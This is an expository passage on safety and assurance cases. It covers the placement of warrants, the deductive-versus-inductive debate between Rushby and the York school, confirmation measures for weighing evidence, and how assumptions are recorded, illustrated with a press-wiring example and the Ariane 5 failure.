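Writers of CAE cases put the warrant in three different places, and the word "argument" changes its meaning accordingly. Bishop and colleagues treat the argument node as a whole as the warrant. They define arguments as statements of "the general ways of arguing being applied in a particular case", together with the validation of any scientific or engineering laws used. Other writers give the node a short name, such as "decomposition by hazard", and put the warrant in the narrative text behind it. It can also go in a side claim. Here is the link between the inspection record and the wiring claim, written all three ways:

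In this example, the whole argument node is the warrant. The claim is that Press 7 is wired as issue C of its drawing shows. The evidence is an inspection record dated 3 March, which lists no differences. The argument is that an electrician who traces every wire against the drawing will find any difference.

The warrant is in the argument's narrative, which explains why the evidence supports the claim. Suppose the claim is that press 7 is wired as issue C of its drawing shows. The evidence is an inspection record from 3 March that shows no differences, and the argument is inspection against the drawing. The narrative says that the electrician traced all 64 wires, and that in an earlier trial on a spare press she had found all 20 faults that a colleague had planted. It adds that she sealed the control cabinet after the inspection and that the seal is unbroken, so nobody has altered the wiring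 since.

THE WARRANT IS A SIDE CLAIM
Claim:       Press 7 is wired as issue C of its drawing shows.
Argument:    Inspection against the drawing.
Side claim:  Any difference that exists today would appear in
             the inspection record.
Evidence:    Inspection record, 3 March: no differences.
```

The first version is the quickest to read, but it omits anything that happened after 3 March. The narrative covers that period and gives some backing, but its four sentences count as one node, so a reviewer who doubts the seal has no separate item to mark as doubtful.

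With a side claim, the writer has to support the warrant like any other claim, here with the trial results and a check of the seal. If a fitter breaks the seal in June, whoever maintains the case can see which claim has lost its support. However, adding a side claim makes the diagram larger and requires more evidence.

It is sensible to make anything that could turn out false or stop being true a side claim, and to leave the explanation in the narrative. Rushby (2015), in *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments*, likewise expects the justification of a step to be a narrative explanation, not a claim.

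The warrant for a step from sub-claims to a claim can also be left in the narrative or made a side claim. In an example by Bloomfield and Rushby, the claim that a test process is sound rests on three sub-claims: that the test oracle (the means of judging whether a test has passed) is sound, that the procedure is sound, and that the software tested is the software that will run. The warrant is that a test process can go wrong only if one of these sub-claims is false. Bloomfield and Rushby make this a side claim and ask for evidence similar to a hazard analysis. If they had left it in the narrative, readers would probably have accepted it as obvious, even though Bloomfield and Rushby expect a proper theory of testing to add several more ways a test process can go wrong.

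### Why a warrant is a rule

In 1895 Lewis Carroll published a short dialogue, "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", which shows what goes wrong when people treat a warrant as one more premise. Achilles offers the Tortoise an argument from Euclid:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

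The Tortoise accepts A and B but does not yet accept Z. Achilles asks him to grant another statement, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants it, then asks why he should accept Z now that he has accepted A, B and C. Achilles then asks him to grant D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants that too, but each statement he grants leads to a request for another, so they never reach Z.

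Achilles' mistake is to keep adding statements when the Tortoise has refused to draw a conclusion. However many statements people accept, they must still follow a rule to get from those statements to another. So every argument needs at least one rule that people follow rather than add as another statement. In CAE, that rule belongs in the argument node, which has a different shape from a claim because it has a different function.

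The international standard for assurance cases, ISO/IEC 15026, makes the same separation. According to *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024), the standard holds that confidence in a conclusion depends on confidence in the premises and on the validity of the inference, which the writer expresses as a justification. A reviewer therefore has to check the premises and the inference of each step separately.

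The distinction is easy to lose because the same sentence can serve either purpose. "Swedes are almost never Catholics" is a piece of information in a book about Sweden and a warrant in the argument about Petersen. In *Toulmin's Warrants* (2002), the philosopher David Hitchcock complains that people who adopt Toulmin's scheme often distort the warrant until it loses what makes it distinctive. Some theorists hold that every argument contains an unstated claim that its conclusion follows. Botting (2021) recounts that Gilbert Plumer opposed this view in 2018, arguing that such claims lead to Carroll's regress.

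A CAE writer who turns a warrant into a side claim seems to be doing exactly what Achilles did. Logically, the side claim does join the premises. Rushby shows this for a step with sub-claims p₁ to pₙ, a claim c and an assumption a. Saying that the step is valid if a is true amounts to

a IMPLIES (p₁ AND … AND pₙ IMPLIES c)

which, by the ordinary laws of logic, is equivalent to

a AND p₁ AND … AND pₙ IMPLIES c

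The reader still needs a rule to get from the longer list of premises to c. Whether this matters depends on the rule. In the third version of the press example, any difference would appear in the record, and the record lists none, so there is none. The reader needs only the rule that if one thing would bring about another, and the second is absent, then the first is absent too. This rule applies to reactors as well as presses, and a reader can follow it without knowing anything about wiring. The Tortoise could refuse to follow it, but he would then have to reject every other argument as well, and no writer could persuade such a reader. The regress stops because people who reason at all already follow the rule.

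Now suppose the side claim says only that nobody has altered the wiring since 3 March. To reach the claim, the reader also has to believe that an electrician who traces every wire will find any difference. Reasonable people could doubt that rule about electricians, so the writer must state it in the argument node or add it to the side claim. A writer can check any step by asking what rule the reader still needs once the side claim is in place. If that rule is more than simple logic, the case should state it.

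Side claims also lead to a different kind of regress. The evidence that nobody has altered the wiring is an unbroken seal, which needs the warrant that nobody can open the cabinet without breaking the seal. A reviewer could ask for evidence of that too, and so on. Unlike Achilles, the writer adds something new about the world at each step. The writer can stop at a point the readers accept, such as the test certificate for that type of seal, or record the last claim as an assumption.

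### Must the sub-claims prove the claim?

Engineers disagree about how strong a warrant has to be. In a deductive step, the claim must be true if everything beneath it is true, whereas in an inductive step, the items beneath the claim only make it likely.

Researchers at the University of York, where GSN originated, accept inductive steps as normal. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) describes safety arguments as "mostly inductive in nature", because nobody can prove with absolute certainty that a system is safe. He thinks the existing notations, which build on Toulmin, already provide everything a good case needs.

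His worked example is a pump that gives patients controlled doses of insulin. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, which he defines as the risk from all hazards having been reduced as low as reasonably practicable. The three sub-claims are that the developers have adequately addressed the risks of low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection, which are the hazards in the pump's hazard log. As drawn, the step from the sub-claims to the top claim is inductive, because all three could be true of an unsafe pump if the log has missed a hazard, such as electric shock.

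Hawkins deals with such gaps by having developers stop after each level of the argument to look for challenges to it and decide how to answer them before going further. He also keeps the argument about risk separate from "confidence arguments", which give reasons to trust the risk argument, such as the competence of the staff.

Rushby thinks that the steps from sub-claims to claims should be deductive. His main argument runs as follows:

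1. Take a step in which the sub-claims p₁ to pₙ only suggest the claim c.
2. There must be some missing claim a that would make the step deductive, so that if a and p₁ to pₙ are all true, c must be true. The writer may have to adjust any sub-claims that conflict with a. If nobody can imagine such an a, the step is simply a fallacy.
3. The doubt in the original step is therefore doubt about a.
4. If the writer knew anything at all about a, it would be irresponsible to leave it out of the case.
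5. The writer did leave it out, and so must be ignorant of a. Nobody can estimate the size of a doubt about something unknown.

For the pump, *a* would be the claim that the log is complete and that the three sub-claims also cover the hazards in combination. Adding this claim lets a reviewer ask how the developers searched for hazards, instead of knowing only that the step is not quite certain.

Rushby then considers whether writers could reduce the doubt without measuring it, by adding claims whose only purpose is to raise confidence. He replies that if such a claim removes a specific doubt, it belongs in the step as a sub-claim. If it doesn't, he suspects it serves no purpose, and nobody can tell when a case has enough such claims. He notes that the York proposal for separate confidence arguments makes cases easier to read but gives no guidance on how much those arguments contribute.

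Another of his reasons concerns reviewing. Cases are too large for anyone to hold in mind at once, so reviewers check them one step at a time. For a deductive step, they need only decide whether the sub-claims imply the claim. An inductive step has an admitted gap between the sub-claims and the claim. If the gap is insignificant, the writer could have called the step deductive. If another part of the case fills it, reviewers can no longer judge the step by itself.

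#### Weighing the argument

The weakest point in the main argument is the assumption that a writer who cannot state a doubt knows nothing about it. Suppose the pump's makers have records on 200 earlier products (the figures are invented), and in 6 of them a hazard came to light that the log had missed. The makers don't know what the new log may have missed, but they can estimate a roughly 3 per cent chance that it has missed something. Rushby could answer that they should then write "the hazard log is complete" as a sub-claim and cite the records as evidence for it. That is good advice, but in giving it he would concede that people can sometimes estimate a doubt whose content they don't know.

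A step is also easier to repair than the argument suggests, because adding the claim "if p₁ to pₙ are true, c is true" makes any step deductive, however absurd. The argument "the press is blue, so it is safe" becomes valid once the writer adds "if the press is blue, it is safe", which has the same role as Achilles' statement C. A deductive form therefore guarantees little by itself, and the added claim is useful only if a reviewer can investigate it separately from the conclusion. A different team can check whether a hazard log is complete by running a second analysis, but a reviewer has no similar way to check "if the developers have addressed these three hazards, the pump is safe".

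Defenders of inductive steps can also reply that adding a premise only moves the doubt. A reviewer of the pump who wondered whether three hazards were enough now wonders whether the log is complete, but the same hazard might be missing, with the same probability as before.

Rushby would agree, since the stated aim of his approach is to locate all uncertainty in the assessment of evidence. He faces much the same objection when he discusses systems that need less assurance. For these, a writer could accept weaker evidence for a strong sub-claim, or use the same evidence to firmly support a weaker sub-claim, which then only suggests the claim above it. Rushby allows the first option and advises against the second, even though the amount of doubt may be the same. He gives the pragmatic reason that reviewers have a rigorous way to evaluate deductive steps but no comparable way to evaluate inductive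 ones.

This defence is fair, but it limits what deductive steps can achieve. Stating "the hazard log is complete" as a claim allows someone to be responsible for it and collect evidence about it, but doesn't make the pump safer or the case stronger until they do.

#### Exceptions nobody has thought of

A more philosophical objection is that no list of conditions is ever complete. Carl Hempel raised this problem for scientific laws. For example, a metal bar lengthens in proportion to the rise in its temperature unless something rigid encases it or someone is hammering one end flat, and the list of exceptions has no end. If even physicists cannot list every exception to a law, a safety engineer can hardly claim to have listed every exception to a step in a case, so every step is strictly inductive. Other philosophers reject Hempel's view.

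Rushby questions the value of calling every step inductive, because the label gives a reviewer no information about which conditions are missing. A writer who calls a step deductive claims to have found all the conditions that matter. In Rushby's words, "this is where we make our stand". He admits that this is hubris as philosophy, but he expects such a definite claim to prompt a better review.

He also accepts that deductive steps may be very hard to write, but replies that assurance is hard and an inductive step only hides the difficulty. Writers can choose most of their sub-claims, as mathematicians choose the intermediate results in a proof, and a skilful choice can make a deductive argument manageable. If the sub-claims that would imply the claim lack enough evidence, he would rather change the system's design than accept a weaker argument.

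### What Assurance 2.0 asks for and what it concedes

Assurance 2.0 builds this preference into CAE. Its standard for a finished argument is Natural Language Deductivism, which Bloomfield and Rushby describe as treating an informal argument as an approximation to a valid proof. The premises are "reasonable or plausible" rather than certain, and so is the conclusion. The philosopher Trudy Govier coined the name to criticize the approach, which she thought misrepresented how people argue informally. Bloomfield and Rushby adopted it anyway because assurance cases are, they argue, much more structured than everyday arguments.

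Three short arguments, adapted from Rushby, show how much of the checking a computer could do:

| Argument | What is wrong | Can software detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| All men are mortal; Socrates is a man; so Socrates is dead | The conclusion does not follow | Yes |
| All men are blue-eyed; Socrates is a man; so Socrates is blue-eyed | The general rule is false | No |
| All men are mortal; Spiderman is a man; so Spiderman is mortal | The particular fact is false | No |

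The false rule about blue eyes is like a bad step from sub-claims to a claim, and the false fact about Spiderman is like a claim with bad evidence. Both arguments are valid, so only someone who knows the subject can find the fault. An engineer therefore has to judge each warrant in a deductive case as carefully as in an inductive one.

In Assurance 2.0, the steps from evidence to a claim are inductive. An inspection record may be about the wrong press or contain a clerical error, so it can never strictly imply a claim about the wiring. Few interesting claims can be observed directly. Rushby contrasts length, which an engineer can simply measure, with the correctness of a program, which people can in practice only infer from several kinds of indirect evidence. Assessors weigh this evidence together and, if it is strong enough, accept the claim as a settled fact. The argument from that claim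 upwards should be deductive.

Writers often mix the two kinds of step by supporting one claim with both evidence and sub-claims. Rushby separates them by putting a new sub-claim directly above the evidence. This sub-claim states what the evidence shows, so the original claim rests only on sub-claims.

Bloomfield and Rushby also allow inductive steps higher up in the argument, provided that the writer acknowledges them. Their rule is that reasoning should be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". Early in a project, many steps will have gaps because the design is unfinished. They suggest giving each of these steps a side claim, "something missing here", with no evidence beneath it. This makes the step formally deductive, and the unsupported claim is a visible record that the work is incomplete.

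The same device appears in an example where a case relies on probabilities supplied by experts. The example lists two doubts, whether the experts' figures are valid and whether the experts would give the same figures again. Because there may be more, it adds a third item called "other doubts". No one can test this item, but it prevents readers from taking the list as complete.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the name Natural Language Deductivism to a looser standard. Under this standard, a safety case is expected to mix deductive and inductive steps, and it is logically sound if every deductive step is valid and every inductive step crosses a threshold of probability or credibility set in advance. Assurance 2.0 applies such a threshold only to the steps from evidence to claims. The looser standard also requires someone to show that inductive steps between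 claims cross the threshold, and Rushby's argument about the unknown a is a reason to ask how they would show this. A reviewer who sees the name in a case should therefore check which standard the writer means.

### Little evidence either way

Much of the argument for deductive steps is a prediction that writers will formulate better sub-claims and reviewers will find more faults. Rushby speculates that the approach will suit cases about software correctness better than cases about whole-system safety, and says that experiments are needed to find out.

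Rigour may also have drawbacks. Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, doubts that translating assurance arguments into formal logic improves them enough to justify the effort, and warns that fewer people may be able to read them. Natural Language Deductivism avoids most of this problem by using ordinary language, but a case full of side claims is still longer and harder to follow.

The evidence for Toulmin's method is no better. Leonard Adelman and colleagues tested whether analysing arguments with Toulmin's elements helped people judge their soundness, using two magazine articles written for the experiment. The results were inconclusive, and the researchers advised caution about the claimed value of software tools based on his scheme. Rushby, who reports the experiment, agrees with the advice but thinks the set-up was too unlike the review of an assurance case to settle much. Magazine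 readers read a prose argument once, whereas assessors may spend months on a case, know the technology and can demand more evidence from the people who wrote it.

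## Attaching evidence to a claim and weighing it

Assurance 2.0 puts another claim between the inspection record for press 7 and the claim that the press is wired as its drawing shows. This intermediate claim is that on 3 March an electrician compared every wire with the drawing and found no differences. Anyone can confirm it by reading the record. It is harder to establish that the wiring matches the drawing, because the electrician may have missed something.

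### Measured claims and useful claims

Bloomfield and Rushby call the lower claim the measured claim because it describes what the evidence is. The upper one is the useful claim, which states what the evidence means for the case. An evidence incorporation block connects the record to the measured claim, and a substitution block usually connects the measured claim to the useful claim.

Their standard example comes from software testing. Engineers write tests from a program's requirements and record how much of the code the tests exercise. A demanding target is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which roughly means that the tests have shown each condition in a decision changing the outcome by itself. In outline, the two steps are:

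```
USEFUL CLAIM
The program contains no unreachable code.
      ^
SUBSTITUTION
Side claim: the tools measured coverage on the
executable code, not the source code.
      ^
MEASURED CLAIM
Tests written from the requirements reached MC/DC
coverage and found no faults.
      ^
EVIDENCE INCORPORATION
Side claim: the test records are trustworthy.
      ^
EVIDENCE
Records of the test campaign.
```

The warrant for the upper step is a theory of testing. If tests written only from the requirements exercise all the code, every part of the code can run while the program is doing something required of it. The side claim is necessary because a compiler can add code that is not in the source.

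Joining the two claims hides the warrant. If the writer had put "no unreachable code" directly above the test records, a reviewer could have confirmed that the records were genuine and the coverage figure correct, then approved the step without asking what coverage has to do with unreachable code.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, show the danger with a story from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force asked a group of statisticians in New York where to add armour to its planes. It had counted the bullet holes in planes that came back damaged:

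| Section of plane | Bullet holes per square foot |
|---|---|
| Engine | 1.11 |
| Fuel system | 1.55 |
| Fuselage | 1.73 |
| Rest of plane | 1.8 |

The useful claim for placing armour is about survival, but the measured claim beneath it is only about damage. A writer who separates them has to explain how damage relates to survival, and will then notice that every plane in the count had survived. The fuselage had the most holes of the named sections, which shows that a plane can take hits there and still get home, not that the fuselage needs the armour. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore advised putting the armour where the holes were not, which here means the engine.

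Wald's step also needs the side claim that enemy fire hit every section about equally often per square foot. If gunners rarely hit engines, the low count of engine hits would not show that such hits were deadly.

### Sources of evidence

In their 1998 paper, Bishop and Bloomfield list four main sources of evidence: the design, the development process, reliability testing and field experience. Analysis should have its own row, although they mention it only in their examples. Each source leaves a typical question open, which the side claims should answer.

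| Source | Example of a record | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Wiring drawing | Does the machine match it? |
| Development process | Minutes of code reviews | How does the finished program behave? |
| Testing | Results of a test campaign | What happens in situations nobody tested? |
| Field experience | Failure log for the same relay at other plants | Is the new use similar enough? |
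| Analysis | Fault tree or static analysis report | Does the model match the system? |

The choice of evidence often depends on what is available. A claim about the reliability of an established design can rest on field experience, but a new design has none, so its makers have to rely on testing and the development process.

### What makes a record trustworthy

A count of passed tests is of little use without its provenance, meaning where the results came from and how the testers got them. For software, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend recording the versions of the program and its requirements, the set of tests and how the engineers generated them, the tool that measured coverage, the machine that ran the tests, and the test oracle that judged the outcomes. They would keep these records in one package with the results and seal it with a cryptographic checksum, a short code that no longer matches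 the contents if anyone alters them.

The side claim in the evidence incorporation block covers provenance, including whether the test process was sound. The software version is the easiest item to get wrong. If programmers change the software after the tests, the test report is still accurate, but it describes a version that won't be used.

The competence of the people who produced the evidence matters most where the evidence is a judgement. The quality of a hazard analysis depends on how well the analysts knew the plant, so the case should show that they knew it. For a similar reason, Bishop and Bloomfield include the results of quality and safety audits in a safety case.

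One item of evidence should normally be a whole test campaign rather than a single test. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that even evidence that looks like one judgement often involves many. For example, one of the 71 objectives in DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, is that "software load control is established", which someone has to check for every file that engineers load onto the aircraft. These checks belong in the evidence package, where specialists can review them. If the specialists later rerun a few tests, they update the package, and the case's author only has to check that the measured claim still holds.

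Trustworthy evidence can still be unimportant. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) explains this with distinctions borrowed from the courtroom. Relevant evidence is immaterial if it would not change the outcome of the case, and a writer can leave it out. The remaining evidence varies in probative value, depending on how strongly it justifies the inference drawn from it and on the rest of the case.

### Measuring the weight of evidence

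An assessor's confidence in a claim after seeing the evidence can be a misleading measure of probative value, because someone who was already confident will still be confident after seeing worthless evidence. Philosophers have therefore proposed confirmation measures, which compare two probabilities. Both are an assessor's subjective estimates.

In the formulas, c is the useful claim, ¬c is its negation ("not c") and e is the evidence. P(c) is the assessor's confidence in the claim before seeing the evidence, and P(c | e) is the confidence afterwards. P(e | c) is the probability of getting this evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | ¬c) is the probability of getting it if the claim is false. Three of the best-known measures are:

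Keynes = log [ P(c | e) / P(c) ]

Good = log [ P(e | c) / P(e | ¬c) ]

Kemeny-Oppenheim = [ P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c) ] / [ P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c) ]

The economist John Maynard Keynes proposed his measure in 1921. I. J. Good's measure comes from his wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing, and John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim published theirs in 1952. All three are positive when the evidence supports the claim, zero when it makes no difference and negative when it counts against the claim. The logarithm can have any base above 1, and the figures below use base 10. The Kemeny-Oppenheim measure is the easiest to interpret because it always lies between −1 and 1.

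Good's measure and the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure both take into account how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. People building a case seldom consider this, because they are looking for support. Both measures depend only on the ratio of P(e | c) to P(e | ¬c), so they always rank evidence in the same order.

#### An invented example

Suppose that c is the claim that press 7 is wired correctly, and e is a clean inspection record. If the wiring is correct, the record will be clean with a probability of 0.95, since an inspector occasionally reports a difference that isn't there. An electrician who traces every wire would miss a real difference one time in ten, so P(e | ¬c) is 0.10. The measure is then

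(0.95 − 0.10) / (0.95 + 0.10) = 0.85 / 1.05 ≈ 0.81

Now suppose that a supervisor only glances into the cabinet and would overlook nine differences out of ten. P(e | ¬c) rises to 0.90, and the measure falls to

(0.95 − 0.90) / (0.95 + 0.90) = 0.05 / 1.85 ≈ 0.03

The two records might have identical wording. The table also gives the other measures for an assessor who starts out 50 per cent confident.

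| | Electrician traces every wire | Supervisor glances inside |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny-Oppenheim | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Good | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Keynes | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Confidence afterwards | 90.5% | 51.4% |

An assessor who was 95 per cent confident before the supervisor's glance would still be about 95 per cent confident after it. Someone who saw only the final figure might mistake the glance for strong evidence.

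Strong evidence can also leave a claim improbable. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a medical test that never misses a disease but wrongly gives a positive result for 10 per cent of healthy people. If 1 per cent of the population has the disease, testing 1,000 people will give 10 correct positives and 99 false ones. A person who tests positive therefore has only about a 9 per cent chance of being ill, yet the Kemeny-Oppenheim value of a positive result is 0.82. A writer needs the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure to choose good evidence and P(c | e) to decide whether to believe the claim.

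### Choosing the next piece of evidence

When the first evidence is not enough, teams often collect more of the same kind. Bloomfield and Rushby use a formula to show why this adds little. If e₁ is the evidence already in hand and e₂ is the new evidence,

P(c | e₁ and e₂) / P(c | e₁) = P(e₂ | c and e₁) / P(e₂ | e₁)

The left side is the factor by which e₂ raises confidence. It is large when e₂ would be unlikely given e₁ alone but likely if the claim is also true. After a thousand successful tests, another success is already likely, so they suggest looking for a different kind of evidence, such as static analysis.

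The press example, again with invented figures, shows how big the difference can be. The electrician's inspection has raised confidence to 90.5 per cent. If she missed a fault the first time, she will probably miss it again. If the probability of that is 0.90, a second clean record from her raises confidence only to 90.9 per cent. A colleague with an instrument that sends a current through each wire might miss the same fault with a probability of only 0.10, in which case a clean result from him raises confidence to 98.9 per cent.

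### The test oracle

Bloomfield and Rushby work through a less obvious case in their 2020 manifesto for Assurance 2.0. The claim is that a test oracle is sound, meaning it passes the outcomes it should and fails the rest. As evidence, the developers offer an extensive validation of the oracle against the previous version of the system. This evidence seems strong enough that an assessor might well rate P(c | e) as "high".

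A critic then asks how the previous version is relevant to this one. The oracle judges outcomes against the requirements, which in the example have changed "a little". The old validation could not show how the oracle handles the changed requirements, and it would have given the same result even if the oracle were now wrong about them. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure is zero and the evidence has no value, unless the developers know more about how the oracle works and which requirements the changes affect.

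The old validation deserves more than zero weight for the claim as a whole. It would probably have caught an oracle that misjudges an unchanged requirement, which would also make the oracle unsound. The developers could split the claim in two, keeping the old validation for the unchanged requirements and running new checks for the changed ones. The old validation is worthless only for the changed requirements, but a single faulty judgement there could let a dangerous fault through.

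In a 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby quantify how a weak oracle affects test results. They build a Bayesian network, a model in which the probability of each item depends on the items it derives from. The system and the oracle derive from the same specification, so an error in the specification can affect both. On their assumptions, a correct system passes its tests 98.5 per cent of the time, and an incorrect one passes 33 per cent of the time. These probabilities give successful tests a Kemeny-Oppenheim value of about 0.50.

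Bloomfield and Rushby then require the specification to be clearly testable before testing begins, which makes a sound oracle more likely. An incorrect system now passes only 13 per cent of the time, and the value rises to about 0.76. Confidence in a system that has passed rises only from 99.5 to 99.9 per cent, because the model assumed from the start that the system was very probably correct. They admit that they "plucked" these figures "from the air", so the example shows how the parts affect each other but is not evidence about real test programmes.

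### Evidence that seems to support a claim

Compound claims can make evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose someone draws a card and reports only that it is an ace. The chance that it is the ace of hearts rises from 1 in 52 to 1 in 4, so the evidence strongly supports that claim. The ace of hearts is red, but learning that the card is an ace doesn't change the chance that it is red. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore require support for every part of a compound claim. Test results, for example, support only the first half of "the software meets its specification and the specification is right".

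Evidence can count against the claim it seems to confirm. Good showed this with the claim that all ravens are black. Suppose we live in one of two worlds. One has 100 black ravens and no white ones, and the other has 1,000 black ravens and one white one. Each also has a million other birds. A bird picked at random is about ten times as likely to be a black raven in the second world, where the claim is false, so picking a black raven gives a Kemeny-Oppenheim value of about −0.82.

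A badly written program would be expected to produce a long fault log, and it probably has more faults still to find. So a log of 300 software faults, all of them fixed, doesn't necessarily show that few remain, though a team might offer it as evidence of that.

### Words or numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby do not recommend calculating these measures in most cases. They want assessors to consider the same questions using words such as "low", "medium" and "high", and they use numbers mainly for "what if" experiments. The narrative behind the step should explain how far the evidence raises confidence in the claim and whether the evidence would also fit other claims. However, anyone who wants to propagate probabilities up through the whole case needs a number for P(c | e).

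As a compromise, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a verbal scale with a number for each term: certain (1.0), very confident (0.99), confident (0.9), neutral (0.5), surprised (0.1) and very surprised (0.01). Moving from neutral to confident gives a Keynes value of 0.26, which they call "rather lukewarm".

That reading is questionable, because an expert who starts at neutral can score at most 0.30 on this measure, even by becoming certain. An expert who moves from surprised to neutral scores 0.70, although the claim is then no more likely to be true than false. Good's measure gives 0.95 for both moves. A team that sets a pass mark for Keynes's measure would therefore favour evidence for claims that nobody believed at first. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves advise against treating any numerical value as a rigid criterion.

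### Whose probabilities?

The main objection to these probabilities is that they are someone's opinion. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases. Thirteen viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one viewed them positively. Nine called subjectivity a barrier, and one of them asked, if two people choose totally different numbers, "then who do we trust?" Another participant thought a baseless number was worse than none, because people used to trusting numbers in engineering may trust it too.

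The interviewers recruited from their own professional networks, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field. The participants were also mostly discussing methods that score a whole case, whereas a confirmation measure covers one step. But both start from the same kind of estimate, so the objection applies to both. It also applies to ratings given in words, since one assessor's "high" may be another's "medium", and Diemert and colleagues heard the same complaint about qualitative methods.

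Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the figures are subjective and recommend that assessors reach them by consensus. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* uses language models in place of the experts so that others can reproduce the estimates. Estimates can still be wrong, however, even when they are reproducible or a group of experts agrees on them.

Psychologists have also found that people reason badly about probabilities. On the medical test question, where the correct answer is 9 per cent, people answer 85 per cent on average. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that people naturally judge how strongly the evidence supports the claim, so confirmation measures should suit them. If they are right, an assessor asked for P(c | e) may report the strength of the evidence instead, and so give far too high a figure for an unlikely claim.

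Asking assessors for P(e | c) and P(e | ¬c) is therefore safer, and these are usually easier to estimate. Assessors can also check their estimates, because Keynes's ratio P(c | e) / P(c) must equal P(e | c) / P(e), where P(e) is the overall probability of getting the evidence. If their estimates give two different values, at least one estimate is wrong.

Some of these estimates can also be tested. If two assessors disagree about how often an electrician misses a wiring fault, they can settle it by planting faults and counting how many the electrician misses. They cannot test a claim that a team has thought of every hazard this way, because they cannot plant a hazard that no one has thought of. For such a claim, a written reason is more useful to a reviewer than a number.

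## Recording assumptions and keeping them true

The writer of a case eventually reaches a claim that no available evidence can settle. For example, the case for press 7 relies on an unbroken seal on the control cabinet to show that nobody has altered the wiring. This works only if the site's two electricians are the only people who can get a replacement seal. Anyone else with a spare could open the cabinet, move a wire and seal it again. If nobody has checked who has spares, the writer may still claim that only the electricians can get them, but must mark the claim as an assumption because there is no justification for it.

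An assumption makes every claim above it conditional. If the rest of the case is sound, the case shows that the press is safe provided that only the electricians can get seals. If a fitter turns out to have a box of them, the press may still be safe, but the case no longer shows that it is. A manager who reads only the top claim will not see this condition several levels below, so a summary of the case should list the assumptions next to the top claim.

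### Why assumptions stopped counting as evidence

In their 1998 paper, Bishop and Bloomfield counted assumptions as evidence and listed both in a single column of their table of example arguments. For one argument, the column lists a hazard analysis and a fault tree analysis, which are documents anyone can read. For another, it lists the assumption that segregated functions in the software cannot affect each other, which could be false. In their 2020 work on autonomous vehicles, Bloomfield and colleagues instead count assumptions as claims and call evidence "factual".

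Under the later definition, a writer can no longer count an assumption as evidence for a claim. Suppose a fault in a program's display function can overwrite a value that its shutdown function needs. A reviewer who checked only that every claim had evidence beneath it would have found nothing missing under the old definition, but under the new one would find an unsupported claim about segregation and could ask for a test of it. The 1998 paper did tell writers to make their assumptions clear, but its definition made this easy to forget.

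### Side claims, context and residual risks

Writers easily confuse assumptions with other parts of a case. This table gives an example of each for press 7.

| Item | Example | What the writer must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Only the two electricians can get replacement seals | A reason for accepting it and a way to notice if it fails |
| Supported side claim | Nobody has altered the wiring since 3 March | Evidence, here the unbroken seal |
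| Context | "Cleaning" means the operators' daily wipe-down | A clear definition |
| Accepted residual risk | Lightning could weld the door switch shut | An estimate of the risk and a decision to accept it |

People sometimes call a side claim an assumption, as Bloomfield and Rushby mention in their 2020 manifesto, and this is part of why side claims cause confusion. A side claim is an assumption only if the writer asserts it without support.

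Context is harder to separate from assumptions because a statement of scope can contain a prediction. "The press operates in a hall below 30°C" might mean that the case does not cover higher temperatures, or that the hall will not reach them. The second meaning is an assumption, and the first relies on the assumption that someone will stop the press when the hall gets too hot.

A residual risk is a doubt that the developers have examined and decided to accept. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system designed to withstand two faults, where experience suggests that two is enough. The writer can assume that there will never be more than two faults and attach a probability to that assumption, or record the possibility of a third fault as a defeater (a specific reason for doubt) and leave it in the case as a residual risk. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer the defeater because using one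 acknowledges the concern more openly. It also leads the developers to consider what a third fault would do, which they could easily skip if they had assumed that one would never happen.

Doubts fall into three levels according to their risk, which is likelihood multiplied by consequences. A significant doubt is above the threshold for concern by itself, so the developers must remove or reduce it. A minor doubt is below the threshold, but many of them together might exceed it. For example, when a static analysis tool leaves some questions for fallible human reviewers, ten might be acceptable but a hundred would not. Negligible doubts stay below the threshold even in large numbers.

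### Assumptions nobody wrote down

Some assumptions enter a case through the wording of its claims. A writer who claims that "the alarm warns the control room crew" assumes that somebody is in the control room at night. "The mean time between failures last year was 400 hours" has no meaning unless the system failed at least twice. Bloomfield and Rushby make the same point with the fraction x/y, which makes sense only if y is not zero. A writer can find many of these assumptions by asking what would make each claim meaningless or irrelevant, as well as what would make it false.

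Assumptions also come from omitted side claims, like those missing from the outline vehicle case. Bloomfield and colleagues discuss one safeguard there, a monitor that compares the distance measured by a laser sensor with the distance from a pair of cameras. If a writer drew this step without a side claim, the reader would probably assume that the two sensors do not fail together, though thick fog might affect both. Elsewhere in the same work, Bloomfield and colleagues warn engineers not to assume that failures are independent, and advise using experimental data on how failures coincide where possible.

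An assumption in software reused from Ariane 4 led to the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996, less than a minute into its flight. Ariane 4's engineers had left some number conversions in the navigation software unprotected because they agreed that the values could not grow too large. This was true on Ariane 4's flight path, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, so one value overflowed and both navigation units shut down. The inquiry board found that the mass of documentation had in effect hidden the assumption from outside reviewers.

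### Recording and monitoring an assumption

GSN has a separate node for assumptions, while a CAE writer marks the claim itself. The mark is only a label, so the text behind it has to explain who accepted the assumption, why, and what would show it to be false. An entry for press 7 might read:

```
ASSUMPTION A4
Only the two site electricians can get replacement seals.

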